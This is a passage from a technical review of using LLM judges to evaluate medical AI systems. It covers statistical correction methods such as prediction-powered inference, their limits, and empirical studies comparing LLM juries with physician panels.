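An automated grader can fail more badly when it compares systems. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) considers a judge that marks yes/no questions using its own answers as the key. If newer models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong, the judge marks each improvement as an error and ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of accuracy. Even a judge that marks 95% of answers correctly can misstate a system's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, so without further assumptions its ranking of two systems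 is safe only if they differ by more than 10 points.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

If evaluators know how often the judge errs, they can work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the judge would flag 5% of answers even if none were bad. Each percentage point of bad answers then adds 0.80 points of correct flags and removes 0.05 points of false ones, a net rise of 0.75. So the evaluator subtracts the 5% and divides by 0.75:

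true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.04.

This corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. Only 32,000 of the 80,000 flags (40%) are right, and 8,000 of the answers that passed are bad.

The formula is also very sensitive to errors in its inputs. Evaluators estimate the judge's specificity from answers that physicians have found acceptable. With 200 such answers, an estimate of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Across that range, the calculated true failure rate rises from zero at 92% specificity to 7.7% at 98%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 1,800 acceptable answers.

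*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI shopping and film recommendations, had far too few labels to correct its film results reliably. It estimated the judge's specificity from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

The corrected figure therefore needs a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones, such intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never did. But intervals that account for this uncertainty can be wide, averaging between 18 and 27 percentage points for the win rates of six chatbots.

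Evaluators would like to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of scientific peer review. Its judge decided whether items from two reviews were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, although the labelled set contained no such pairs. They call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

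*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can make a comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where random flagging would give 1. The correction formula divides by the excess over 1, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's own. Fiedler recommends reporting this excess for each model separately before trusting a corrected comparison. A hospital whose vendor has just changed the underlying model has the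 same problem, because its old labels describe how the judge handled the previous model's letters.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error directly, without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades every answer and physicians grade a random sample. The estimate is

F + (P − f),

where F is the share of all answers that the judge flags, f is the share it flags in the sample, and P is the share of the sample that physicians find bad.

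Suppose the judge flags 8% of 100,000 answers as bad. Physicians grade a sample of 300 from the full set and find 14 bad, or 4.7%, while the judge flags 27 of the same 300, or 9%. The judge overstated the rate by 4.3 points in the sample, so the estimated rate for all 100,000 answers is 8 − 4.3 = 3.7%. This is lower than the physicians' 4.7% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average.

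A noisy judge may not deserve that much influence. A refinement known as PPI++ scales its contribution by a factor λ, usually between 0 and 1:

P + λ(F − f).

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Evaluators choose the value that makes the estimate most stable. For the example judge, that value is about 0.39, which gives 4.3%.

With the best λ and a very large number of automated grades, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times the variance from the physicians' labels alone, where r is the correlation between the automated grader's verdicts and the physicians'. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is equivalent to multiplying the number of physician labels by 1/(1 − r²). With r = 0.7, that factor is 1.96, and 300 physician labels give the same precision as about 588 would alone. With r = 0.5 they give the same precision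 as 400, and with r = 0.9 as nearly 1,600.

The correlation can be much lower than the agreement rate suggests. The example judge agrees with physicians on 94% of answers, but r is only 0.54, so 300 physician labels combined with the judge's grades give an estimate about as precise as 425 physician labels alone. A program that flagged 4% of answers at random would report the correct failure rate, but its correlation with physicians would be zero, so it would save no labels.

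The choice of method matters as much as the choice of judge. The table is for the example judge, with 300 randomly chosen physician labels and a very large set of automated grades.

| Method | 95% margin of error on the 4% rate | Equivalent number of physician labels |
|---|---|---|
| Physician labels alone | ±2.2 points | 300 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±3.4 points | 125 |
| Plain PPI | ±2.6 points | 212 |
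| PPI++ with the best λ | ±1.9 points | 425 |

The first correction and plain PPI both do worse than leaving the judge out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that plain PPI has a smaller variance than the first correction in large samples, and that the tuned version of PPI reaches the theoretical optimum for yes/no grades.

PPI achieves this precision under a stricter requirement, that the physicians' sample resemble the answers under evaluation. Evaluators often label a harder set on purpose, to see more failures. If 20% of the answers in that set were bad, the example judge's misses and false alarms would cancel out, so PPI would have no average error to correct and would leave the 8% unchanged. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 4%, as long as the judge's error rates were the same on hard and ordinary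 cases. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason, but Fiedler's biology questions show that stable error rates are a strong assumption.

Measured gains from PPI are modest. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the quality of product search results from 30 human labels and 60,000 queries graded by Claude 3 Sonnet, an old model. The standard error fell by 21%, so the 30 labels gave the precision of about 48. Automated grading cost $946, nearly all of it unnecessary, because 3,000 automated grades gave almost the same precision as 60,000. Beyond about 100 automated grades per human label, only more human labels help. PPI was still useful in a live search system, where 100 human labels were enough to rank three versions in the order a later customer test confirmed. The automated grades alone could not distinguish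 the versions.

### The factor-of-two limit

Better statistics cannot extract much more from the same grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that tuned PPI is the best unbiased method for yes/no grades, provided that evaluators sample answers at random and the method treats the judge as a black box. A later version of their paper specifies that the sampling must not adapt to earlier results. They also show that if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the tested system's pass rate, r² cannot exceed one half, so the gain cannot exceed two. Such a judge can at most halve the number of physician labels needed, however many answers it grades.

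This is because such a judge makes at least as many errors as there are bad answers to find. Suppose 4% of a system's answers are bad and the judge also errs on 4% of answers. At best, the judge catches every bad answer and all its errors are false alarms, so it flags 8% of answers and half the flags are wrong. That gives an r² of 0.48, and 300 physician labels combined with the judge give as precise an estimate as 576 labels without it. If all its errors were misses instead, the judge would miss every bad answer and would not reduce the number of labels needed.

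Most judges fall short of the ceiling of a twofold gain. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot test, the gain stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no increased the gain, but it was still below two when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

A judge escapes the limit by making fewer errors than the system it grades. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε of the system's errors, the gain is at most 2/ε. If the judge erred on 1% of answers and the system on 4%, ε would be one quarter and the gain at most eight. A yes/no judge with that error rate, whose only errors were flagging good answers as bad, would reach a gain of about 4.8, so 300 labels would be as useful as more than 1,400 without the judge.

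An automated judge can more than halve the number of physician labels needed where grading is much easier than answering. This may well be the case when the judge has a physician's reference answer or precise criteria, even if it could not have written the answer itself. But savings this large get harder to achieve as medical systems improve. When a system fails on only 1% of answers, the judge has to be wrong on fewer than 1% to more than halve the labels.

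Disagreement among physicians also limits how many labels a grader can replace. In HealthBench, physicians agreed with one another barely more often than they marked a criterion as met, so a judge that agreed with them equally often would be only just outside the factor-of-two condition. Its correlation with a single physician's marks would be about 0.36, the same as the physicians' kappa, so 300 physician labels combined with the judge would be only as informative as about 345 labels alone.

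### When data cannot reveal the judge's bias

Many evaluators ask an LLM judge which of two answers is better, then try to adjust statistically for its known preference for long answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone do not provide enough information for this adjustment. When longer answers win more often, they may be better or the judge may favour length, and a statistical model can shift any amount of credit from quality to length without changing any of its predicted verdicts. In 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how to divide the credit between quality and length.

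Adjustment software still returns a number because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful in medicine, where the longer answer may be the one that includes the warning signs. Xu and colleagues found that adjustment helped only when the correlation between quality and length was low, and did harm when the correlation exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

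Evaluators can get the missing information by collecting trusted labels for ten or more answers and checking whether the adjustment brings the judge closer to those labels. They can also write the same content in a short and a long version, so that any preference between the two must come from presentation. Bias toward whichever answer comes first is easier to measure, because evaluators can swap the order. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges and found strong length bias in several cheap models, while adjustment made no difference for the leading ones.

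When physicians have supplied only a small number of labels, evaluators can still use them to rule out implausible error rates for the automated judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the labelled sample supports. This makes the estimate vary less, but biases it if the range is wrong. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. Those gains are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels, and they were largest when labels were scarcest.

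### When several ratings are defensible

All these corrections move the judge's figure toward the physicians' labels, so they also reproduce any fault in how evaluators collected those labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine cases where more than one rating is reasonable. Suppose a physician thinks a reply could reasonably be rated either safe or unsafe, and ticks "safe" because the form allows only one answer. If the judge returns "unsafe", the usual measure counts an error even though the physician would have accepted that rating.

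Such forced choices can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The model that ranked best by the usual measures performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable ratings. Toxicity is more subjective than a drug dose, so the figure may not carry over to medicine, but toxicity ratings are probably closer to the disputes over chatbots' replies to suicidal users.

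Their remedy is to ask raters for every option they consider reasonable. The evaluator then has to decide, as a matter of policy, how much support a rating needs before it counts. A hospital might treat a reply as unsafe if even a fifth of physicians consider "unsafe" a reasonable rating. PPI cannot determine that threshold, and if it uses forced labels, it will precisely estimate how often physicians pick each option when allowed only one, rather than how many consider it reasonable.

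### Escalation with a guarantee

Evaluators can also trust the judge on some answers and send the rest to physicians. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a rule for doing this that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. The judge model simulates several annotators, and the extent of their agreement determines the confidence score for each verdict. Evaluators accept verdicts that score above a threshold and pass the others to a stronger model. If no model's confidence score is high enough, the answer goes to a person.

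To get the guarantee, evaluators start with a very strict threshold and compare the accepted verdicts with human labels. They then relax the threshold step by step for as long as the data show, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%, that at least 95% of accepted verdicts match the human labels. Showing this takes 59 labelled answers above the threshold if there are no disagreements, and about 155 if there are three.

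Agreement with physicians is the wrong thing to guarantee when bad answers are rare. Suppose evaluators accept every answer the example judge passes and send every answer it flags to physicians. Physicians then read 8% of the answers, and 99.1% of the accepted ones are truly acceptable. This rule would satisfy a guarantee of 99% agreement, but physicians would never see a fifth of all the bad answers.

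A safety rule should instead guarantee that it escalates a minimum share of bad answers. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at least 95%, evaluators need a sample of 59 bad answers, and the rule must escalate all of them. At a failure rate of 4%, physicians would have to label nearly 1,500 randomly chosen answers to find 59 bad ones.

Escalation also lowers the measured failure rate if evaluators count only the failures that physicians find, from 4% to 3.2% in the example. Physicians should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, which would reveal some of the missing 0.8%.

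### Rare harms

For severe harms, evaluators usually hope to find no cases at all, and need to know how much reassurance a clean sample gives. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent answers contain no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

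Finding no harmful answers in a sample of 300 shows only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 physician labels, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each. If physicians find one harmful answer, they need about 4,700 labels. A new version of the system needs a new sample unless there is good reason to think the rate has not changed.

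The labels must also be reliable and independent. If physicians notice only half the dangerous answers, a clean sample of 3,000 shows that the rate is below 2 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Many answers about the same few patients also provide less evidence than the same number about different patients. In an example from outside medicine, Xu and colleagues tested a check on whether to adjust a judge. It made no harmful recommendation in 6,000 decisions, but they put the upper limit on its error rate at 6%. By the 3/n rule, about 50 independent decisions would give the same limit.

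PPI is almost useless when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The example judge's false alarms would outnumber its correct flags by more than 60 to one, and adding its grades to 3,000 physician labels would give about the same precision as 3,035 physician labels alone.

A judge can help far more by choosing what physicians read. It would flag about 3,000 of 60,000 answers, few enough for physicians to read them all. If they found nothing harmful, and the judge flags 80% of harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers would probably be below 1 in 16,000. But if the judge fails to flag a certain kind of harm, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, physicians would find no cases of it, however common it was.

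So the smaller number of labels depends on knowing the judge's sensitivity to the harm, and measuring that takes harmful examples. If 1 in 1,000 examples is harmful, finding 59 of them by random sampling would take about 59,000 labels. Physicians can write artificial examples with much less work, but a judge that catches those may still miss harms that nobody thought to include.

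## Grading against a physician's reference answer or the patient's record

An LLM judge can replace more physician labels when its grades agree more closely with physicians' grades. Agreement tends to be closest when the judge can compare an answer with a reliable reference, such as a specialist's own answer or the patient's notes. In a review of 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, Li and colleagues compared three measures of the judges' agreement with human experts.

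| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that match | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Judges generally did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. When they checked 13,290 separate statements about patients' hospital stays, 89% of their verdicts matched the experts'. On replies in mental health counselling, the figure was 73%.

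The medians probably overstate how well the judges agree with experts, because at most 36 of the 134 studies contributed a figure, and researchers whose judge did badly had less reason to publish one. The figures also measure different things. One of the 13 match rates, the 83% from Chen and colleagues, is lenient because it counts agreement with any one of four experts. In another study, 80% of verdicts matched but kappa was only 0.59, because one category dominated. Li and colleagues sensibly decline to pool the results. They also describe a judge whose kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. This is worrying because hospitals need a judge most when the text contains errors.

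### Checking summaries against the patient's notes

A summary is relatively easy to grade automatically because the judge can read the notes it came from. Croxford and colleagues developed their judge on 160 summaries and tested it on another 40. The best version, o3-mini with five graded examples in the prompt, had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82 with the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.85). The physicians' ICC with one another was 0.87 when the researchers first validated the rubric.

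One grading run cost about 5 cents. Each median score came from seven runs, which would cost 35 cents and take about two and a half minutes if run one after another. Seven physicians would need a total of 70 minutes.

The ICC of 0.82 describes the reliability of the average of the judge's and physicians' medians. The correlation between the two medians is about 0.69 by the standard conversion. If the physicians' median counts as correct, a judge with that correlation could make 300 physician labels about as informative as 575. That is close to a twofold gain, which is the limit for many yes/no judges.

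Like rank correlation, this form of the ICC is unaffected by constant differences in strictness between raters. The o3-mini judge usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more, so a hospital would have to correct for that leniency before using the judge's scores to decide which summaries pass.

Croxford and colleagues also replaced one of the physicians with the judge and found no significant change in the group's reliability. This is a weak test, because most of the group were still physicians. In a harder test on a different task, the judge graded 31 lists of patients' active medical problems from another hospital's records, with an expert's list as the reference, and its ICC fell to 0.71. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside model may have to accept lower agreement or train its own model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that hospitals can run on their own computers,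 reached an ICC of only 0.33, or 0.56 after training on physicians' grades.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a Stanford project on discharge summaries, gave its judges a narrower question. Physicians listed the key facts that each summary should contain, and a jury of ten LLMs voted on whether each fact was there. On summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, and a single physician's was 0.67. The confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.66–0.92 and 0.49–0.83), but the jury was statistically non-inferior to one physician. A jury of three models also passed that test at lower cost. Such a jury checks only for the listed facts, so it would miss the omission of a fact that the physicians forgot to list, or an invented fact elsewhere in the summary.

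### Comparing an answer with a specialist's

In an electronic consultation, or eConsult, a specialist uses the patient's record to answer another doctor's written question, without seeing the patient. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 40 eConsults from Stanford. GPT-4.1 answered each question, and three internal medicine physicians judged whether its advice was compatible with the specialist's. By majority vote, they judged 20 answers compatible and 20 incompatible.

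The best judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority vote (interval 0.47 to 0.90), which Wu and colleagues compare with 0.69 to 0.90 for the individual physicians. But each physician's own vote counted towards the majority, which raised the physicians' figures. Kappa between pairs of physicians was only 0.34, 0.57 and 0.59, while kappa between DeepSeek R1 and each physician was 0.55, 0.61 and 0.65. The judge therefore did better relative to the physicians than the comparison with the majority vote suggests, although 40 cases are too few to establish that it was better than they were.

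A more systematic method reached a kappa of only 0.40, although Wu and colleagues had expected it to work best. An LLM split each AI answer into separate claims, about 25 on average, and a second step checked each claim against the specialist's answer. An AI answer counted as compatible if the specialist's answer supported at least 80% of its claims.

It did worse because it gave every claim equal weight, while the physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict. If the specialist's answer covers 12 of the AI's claims and supports 11 of them, support among those 12 is 92%, even if the remaining claim is to start a drug that the specialist advised against. The specialists' answers also did not address 49% of the claims. The AI answers contained many extra details, and their absence from the specialist's answer did not show whether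 they were right or wrong.

The judge that read whole answers was explicitly instructed to mark an answer as incompatible if it recommended a drug or intervention that the specialist had not. Its prompt included an example about an underactive thyroid, in which the specialist wanted new blood tests before changing the dose and the AI raised the dose immediately. Some of the judge's advantage may come from this instruction, which specified what physicians consider decisive. Splitting a text into claims works better when every statement matters on its own, as in the check of 13,290 statements about hospital stays.

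Compatibility with a specialist's answer is also an imperfect measure of quality. If GPT-4.1 gave better advice than the specialist, the judge would correctly call the two answers incompatible, but a hospital would be mistaken to count this as a failure by GPT-4.1.

### MedHELM's jury

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM jury for a much wider range of work. It compares LLMs on dozens of sets of medical tasks, 13 of which require free-text answers. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) each score every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score is the average of the nine ratings.

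To test the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 texts. The jury's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed these figures to the jury's greater self-consistency. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), says that 0.47 may look modest but matches the agreement between clinicians. By the same conversion as before, an ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. A judge with that correlation would make 300 physician labels about as informative as 330.

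The results behind the average differ by task. On 25 answers to patients' questions, the jury reached 0.63 and the clinicians 0.52. On 31 clinical notes, the jury reached 0.31, the clinicians 0.46, and the word-matching measure ROUGE 0.45. The intervals are too wide to show that ROUGE grades notes better than the jury, but they don't support preferring the jury either.

The MedHELM jury relied less on reference answers than the judges in the other studies. Some references contained details from a patient's record that the tested models had never received, so a strict comparison would have penalised the models unfairly. Bedi and colleagues found that removing the problematic references did not change the models' ranking, which they attribute to the jury using references only when needed. Using references this way protects the results from bad ones, but the verdicts may then depend on the judges'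 own medical knowledge.

Updating the ranking with nine models costs up to $11,739, including about $7,300 for the jury. Physicians would charge far more to grade the same texts, but the jury was validated on 56 texts from two tasks, which is little evidence of how well it grades texts from the other 11.

### A jury tested against specialist panels in Johannesburg

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with patients from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a busy public hospital in Johannesburg. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how pairs of senior specialists reviewed 300 of the cases, with laboratory results and scans.

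The two specialists first studied the case separately. They then met to agree on a diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could have explained the patient's state on admission). Next, they looked at the ward doctors' diagnosis and recorded whether they agreed with it. Finally, they scored a diagnosis by one randomly chosen LLM. The panels scored 300 LLM diagnoses and 30 ward diagnoses, which gave 330 sets of scores for calibration.

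The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Each judge scored 3,334 diagnoses, 300 from the wards and 3,034 from LLMs. For every case, the researchers gave the judges the panel's diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer. The judges scored the diagnosis, differential diagnosis, reasoning and patient safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the three judges' scores.

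To see how well other specialists would do, separate panels re-scored 30 of the LLM diagnoses. These panels saw the same texts as the judges, and neither group saw the patient's case. The table compares the scores from the judges and the re-scoring panels with those from the original panels. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large differences.

| Score | Points by which the jury scored lower | Rank correlation, jury | Rank correlation, re-scoring panels | Jury's typical error before calibration | After calibration |
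|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 1.72 | 1.14 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Patient safety | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The jury ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the panels but scored them about a point lower and rarely gave a 5. The judges may have been harsher because they did not know the case and so could not tell when a different diagnosis was also reasonable. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the re-scoring panels had the same disadvantage and scored only 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than the original panels. The re-scoring panels' correlations are very uncertain because they come from 30 diagnoses. The interval for the safety correlation runs from slightly below zero to almost 0.6.

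### Calibrating the jury's scores

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the harshness with isotonic regression, which translates each score a judge can give into the average score that the panels gave to the same diagnoses, but never translates a higher judge score into a lower panel score. For example, if the panels gave an average of 3.1 to the diagnoses that a judge scored 2, and 2.9 to an equal number that it scored 3, the method would translate both scores to 3.0. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each judge and each type of score, and tested the curves on diagnoses they had left out of the fitting.

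Calibration removed the average difference and reduced the typical error. On the 30 diagnoses that the re-scoring panels also graded, the calibrated jury's scores were about as close to the original panels' scores as the re-scoring panels' were, or closer, on every measure.

But calibration can't add information that the jury's original scores lacked. The curve never reverses the order of two scores, so the rank correlations hardly changed. With a correlation of about 0.5 for safety, the typical error is only about 14% smaller than if every diagnosis received the average safety score. Calibrated scores can therefore give a fair estimate of a system's average safety but still be unreliable for an individual patient.

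The jury was better at ranking systems. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Between the jury and the panels, tau was 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after. The comparison covers only eight sources of diagnoses, because the panels had scored too few diagnoses from the others. Eight sources make 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.78 means that about 25 pairs were in the same order, and calibration improved this by less than one pair. The panels gave three of the eight sources almost equal scores, so a few reversed pairs are not a serious problem. However, the panels and the jury scored the same diagnoses, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for other patients.

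Bassett and colleagues then used the calibrated jury to compare ten LLMs. GPT-5.1 came first, but none of the 330 diagnoses in the calibration sample came from GPT-5.1 or from three of the other nine models. The sample included diagnoses from 23 LLMs, which makes it more likely that the calibration holds for new ones. But the average scores of the ten models differed by less than 15%, so even a small error in how the jury scores a new model could change its rank. Specialists could check the jury's scores for GPT-5.1 by scoring only a few dozen of its diagnoses themselves.

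### Severe misses and correlated errors

Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe miss when the original panel rated a diagnosis dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The jury's severe-miss rate was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for the re-scoring panels. The researchers estimate a 96% probability that the jury's true rate is lower.

These percentages come from very few cases. The jury missed 4 of 95 dangerous diagnoses (95% interval roughly 1% to 10%), and the re-scoring panels missed 2 of 12 (roughly 2% to 48%). On the 12 dangerous diagnoses that both graded, the panels missed 2 and the jury missed at most 1. This evidence is too weak to justify telling a hospital that the jury is four times safer than a panel of specialists.

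The definition also favours a harsh grader. If the panel gave a safety score of 2, the jury could commit a severe miss only if all three judges gave a 5. A judge that gave every diagnosis a 1 would never commit one, but it would be useless. Reports of the severe-miss rate should therefore include the number of safe diagnoses that the jury marks as dangerous. The rate is also based on the jury's original scores. Calibration raises the safety scores by almost a point on average, so anyone who relies on the calibrated scores should count the severe misses again.

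Some of the misses were not really errors of judgment by the LLMs. In one case, the panel gave a low safety score because it believed the LLM being graded had left out tuberculosis, but that LLM had listed it. In another, the panel considered the treatment risky because the patient was young for a stroke, but the judges had not received the patient's age. A third case looks more like a real failure, because the judges focused on the correct final diagnosis and overlooked the danger of a wrong differential diagnosis at admission, when treatment begins.

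The jury of three judges missed four of the 95 dangerous diagnoses. Individually, Claude Opus 4.1 missed five, Gemini 2.5 Pro seven and o3 three, so the jury did worse than o3 alone. Two or more judges missed the same diagnosis five times, which would have been expected less than once if their errors had been independent.

The judges' errors are correlated, and averaging only cancels errors that differ. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error of k judges is

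1/k + (1 − 1/k) × c

times that of a single judge. With c = 0.6, three judges leave 73% of the variance, ten leave 64%, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%. In Johannesburg, all three judges had the same prompt and the same reference diagnosis, and none of them knew the patient's age. A fourth judge with the same prompt would not have known it either.

Averaging did improve the order of the scores slightly. The jury's rank correlation for safety was 0.52, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for the individual judges. The ten-model jury in the Stanford discharge summary project gained more, agreeing with physicians substantially better than any of its members alone. Those judges only had to decide whether a listed fact appeared in a summary. Mistakes on such a task may often be reading errors, which would vary from model to model. Judging danger from incomplete information seems more likely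 to lead all the models to the same mistake, although neither study tested this explanation.

A jury could also be unfair if its members favoured systems from their own developer, but Rouillard and colleagues found no evidence of this. Judges scored diagnoses from their own developer's models at most 0.04 points higher on average than others, with confidence intervals extending up to about 0.08 points. In the summarisation study, GPT-4o judged its own summaries more harshly than another LLM did. A reference answer or a set of notes probably leaves less room for favouritism than an open question about which answer is better. However, the Johannesburg test would not detect a shared preference among all three judges for LLM diagnoses over ward doctors' diagnoses. This matters because Bassett and colleagues also used the jury to conclude that LLMs outperformed the ward doctors.

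### The work that physicians still did

In the Johannesburg study, the judges only had to compare one set of diagnoses with another, because the panels had already worked out what was wrong with each patient. Physicians no longer did most of the grading, but the evaluation still depended on them for the reference diagnoses. Writing one from a full hospital record is probably more work than scoring an answer against it, and Bassett and colleagues limited the panels to 300 cases because of time and cost.

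The saving came from reusing each reference. Each panel diagnosis was used to grade 11 diagnoses on average, and the same 300 references could be used to grade next year's models with no further specialist time except to check the calibration. This makes the method well suited to comparing systems before a hospital buys one, or to testing an update on old cases. It can't be used in the same form to check diagnoses for new patients, because no panel has studied their cases.

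### Using the jury to find doubtful ward diagnoses

For patients already in hospital, the ward doctors' diagnosis can serve as the reference. Rouillard and colleagues had the jury score the LLMs' diagnoses as if the ward's were correct. When most of the LLMs scored badly for safety, either they or the ward had probably made a mistake. The researchers chose 161 of the panels' 300 cases for this reason and the other 139 more or less at random.

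The panels disagreed with the ward in 137 of the 300 cases. They disagreed more often when the jury's average safety score was lower, and the relationship was roughly linear. The panels had settled on their own diagnosis before they evaluated the ward's, so a hint is less likely to explain the result. A hospital that can review only a few dozen diagnoses a week would find more disputed ones by starting with the lowest scores than by choosing at random.

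The researchers selected more than half of the cases for conflict, so the 137 disagreements cannot be used to estimate how often the wards were wrong. The method also misses cases in which the ward and the LLMs made the same mistake, so specialists would still need to read a random sample of the high-scoring cases.

Bassett and colleagues ran a similar check on the panels. They took 20 cases in which the panels and the LLMs disagreed most and gave both diagnoses to the two most senior panels, and the results favoured the LLMs. Because the cases were selected for extreme disagreement, they reveal little about the panels' overall accuracy, but they suggest that some of the reference diagnoses were wrong. A jury that accurately compared an LLM's correct diagnosis with one of these wrong references would have marked it down.

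## Errors that automated graders miss

An LLM judge can agree well with experts overall and still miss most of the dangerous errors. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on texts from a German university hospital. In one test, the judges had to decide whether each section of a letter to a cancer patient contained an error. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of the errors that clinicians had marked as major or critical, depending on the model and the prompt. The setup that caught 90% also flagged many sound sections and had the lowest agreement with the experts (0.52 on the pass/fail version of Gwet's measure), lower even than the setup that caught 13%.

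An automated judge can agree with experts more often than another judge and still miss more serious errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sections contain a serious error. Judge A catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 200 sound sections, while judge B catches 7 and wrongly flags 10. Judge A agrees with the experts on 79.5% of sections and judge B on 94.7%. A hospital that wants to filter letters before physicians read them should choose judge A, because physicians would read 245 sections and see 45 of the 50 errors, whereas with judge B they would read 17 sections and see only 7 errors.

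Even the most sensitive German setup let through about one serious error in ten (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

The German judges also scored summaries of clinical reports and nursing notes from 1 to 5. Pakull and colleagues examined what would have changed if a judge that had done comparatively well, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with some graded examples in its prompt, had replaced the expert panel. It chose a different score from the panel on 57.2% of the ratings. The human benchmark was an average error of 0.53 points on the reports and 0.82 on the nursing notes, so a single expert would also have differed from the panel quite often.

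The direction of the differences is more worrying. On the report summaries, the judge overrated conciseness almost every time, by 1.3 points on average. Its accuracy scores were too high far more often than too low, and its thoroughness scores were too low. A developer who followed these scores would make the summaries longer and worry too little about whether they were accurate.

### Five judges and six clinicians in Rwanda

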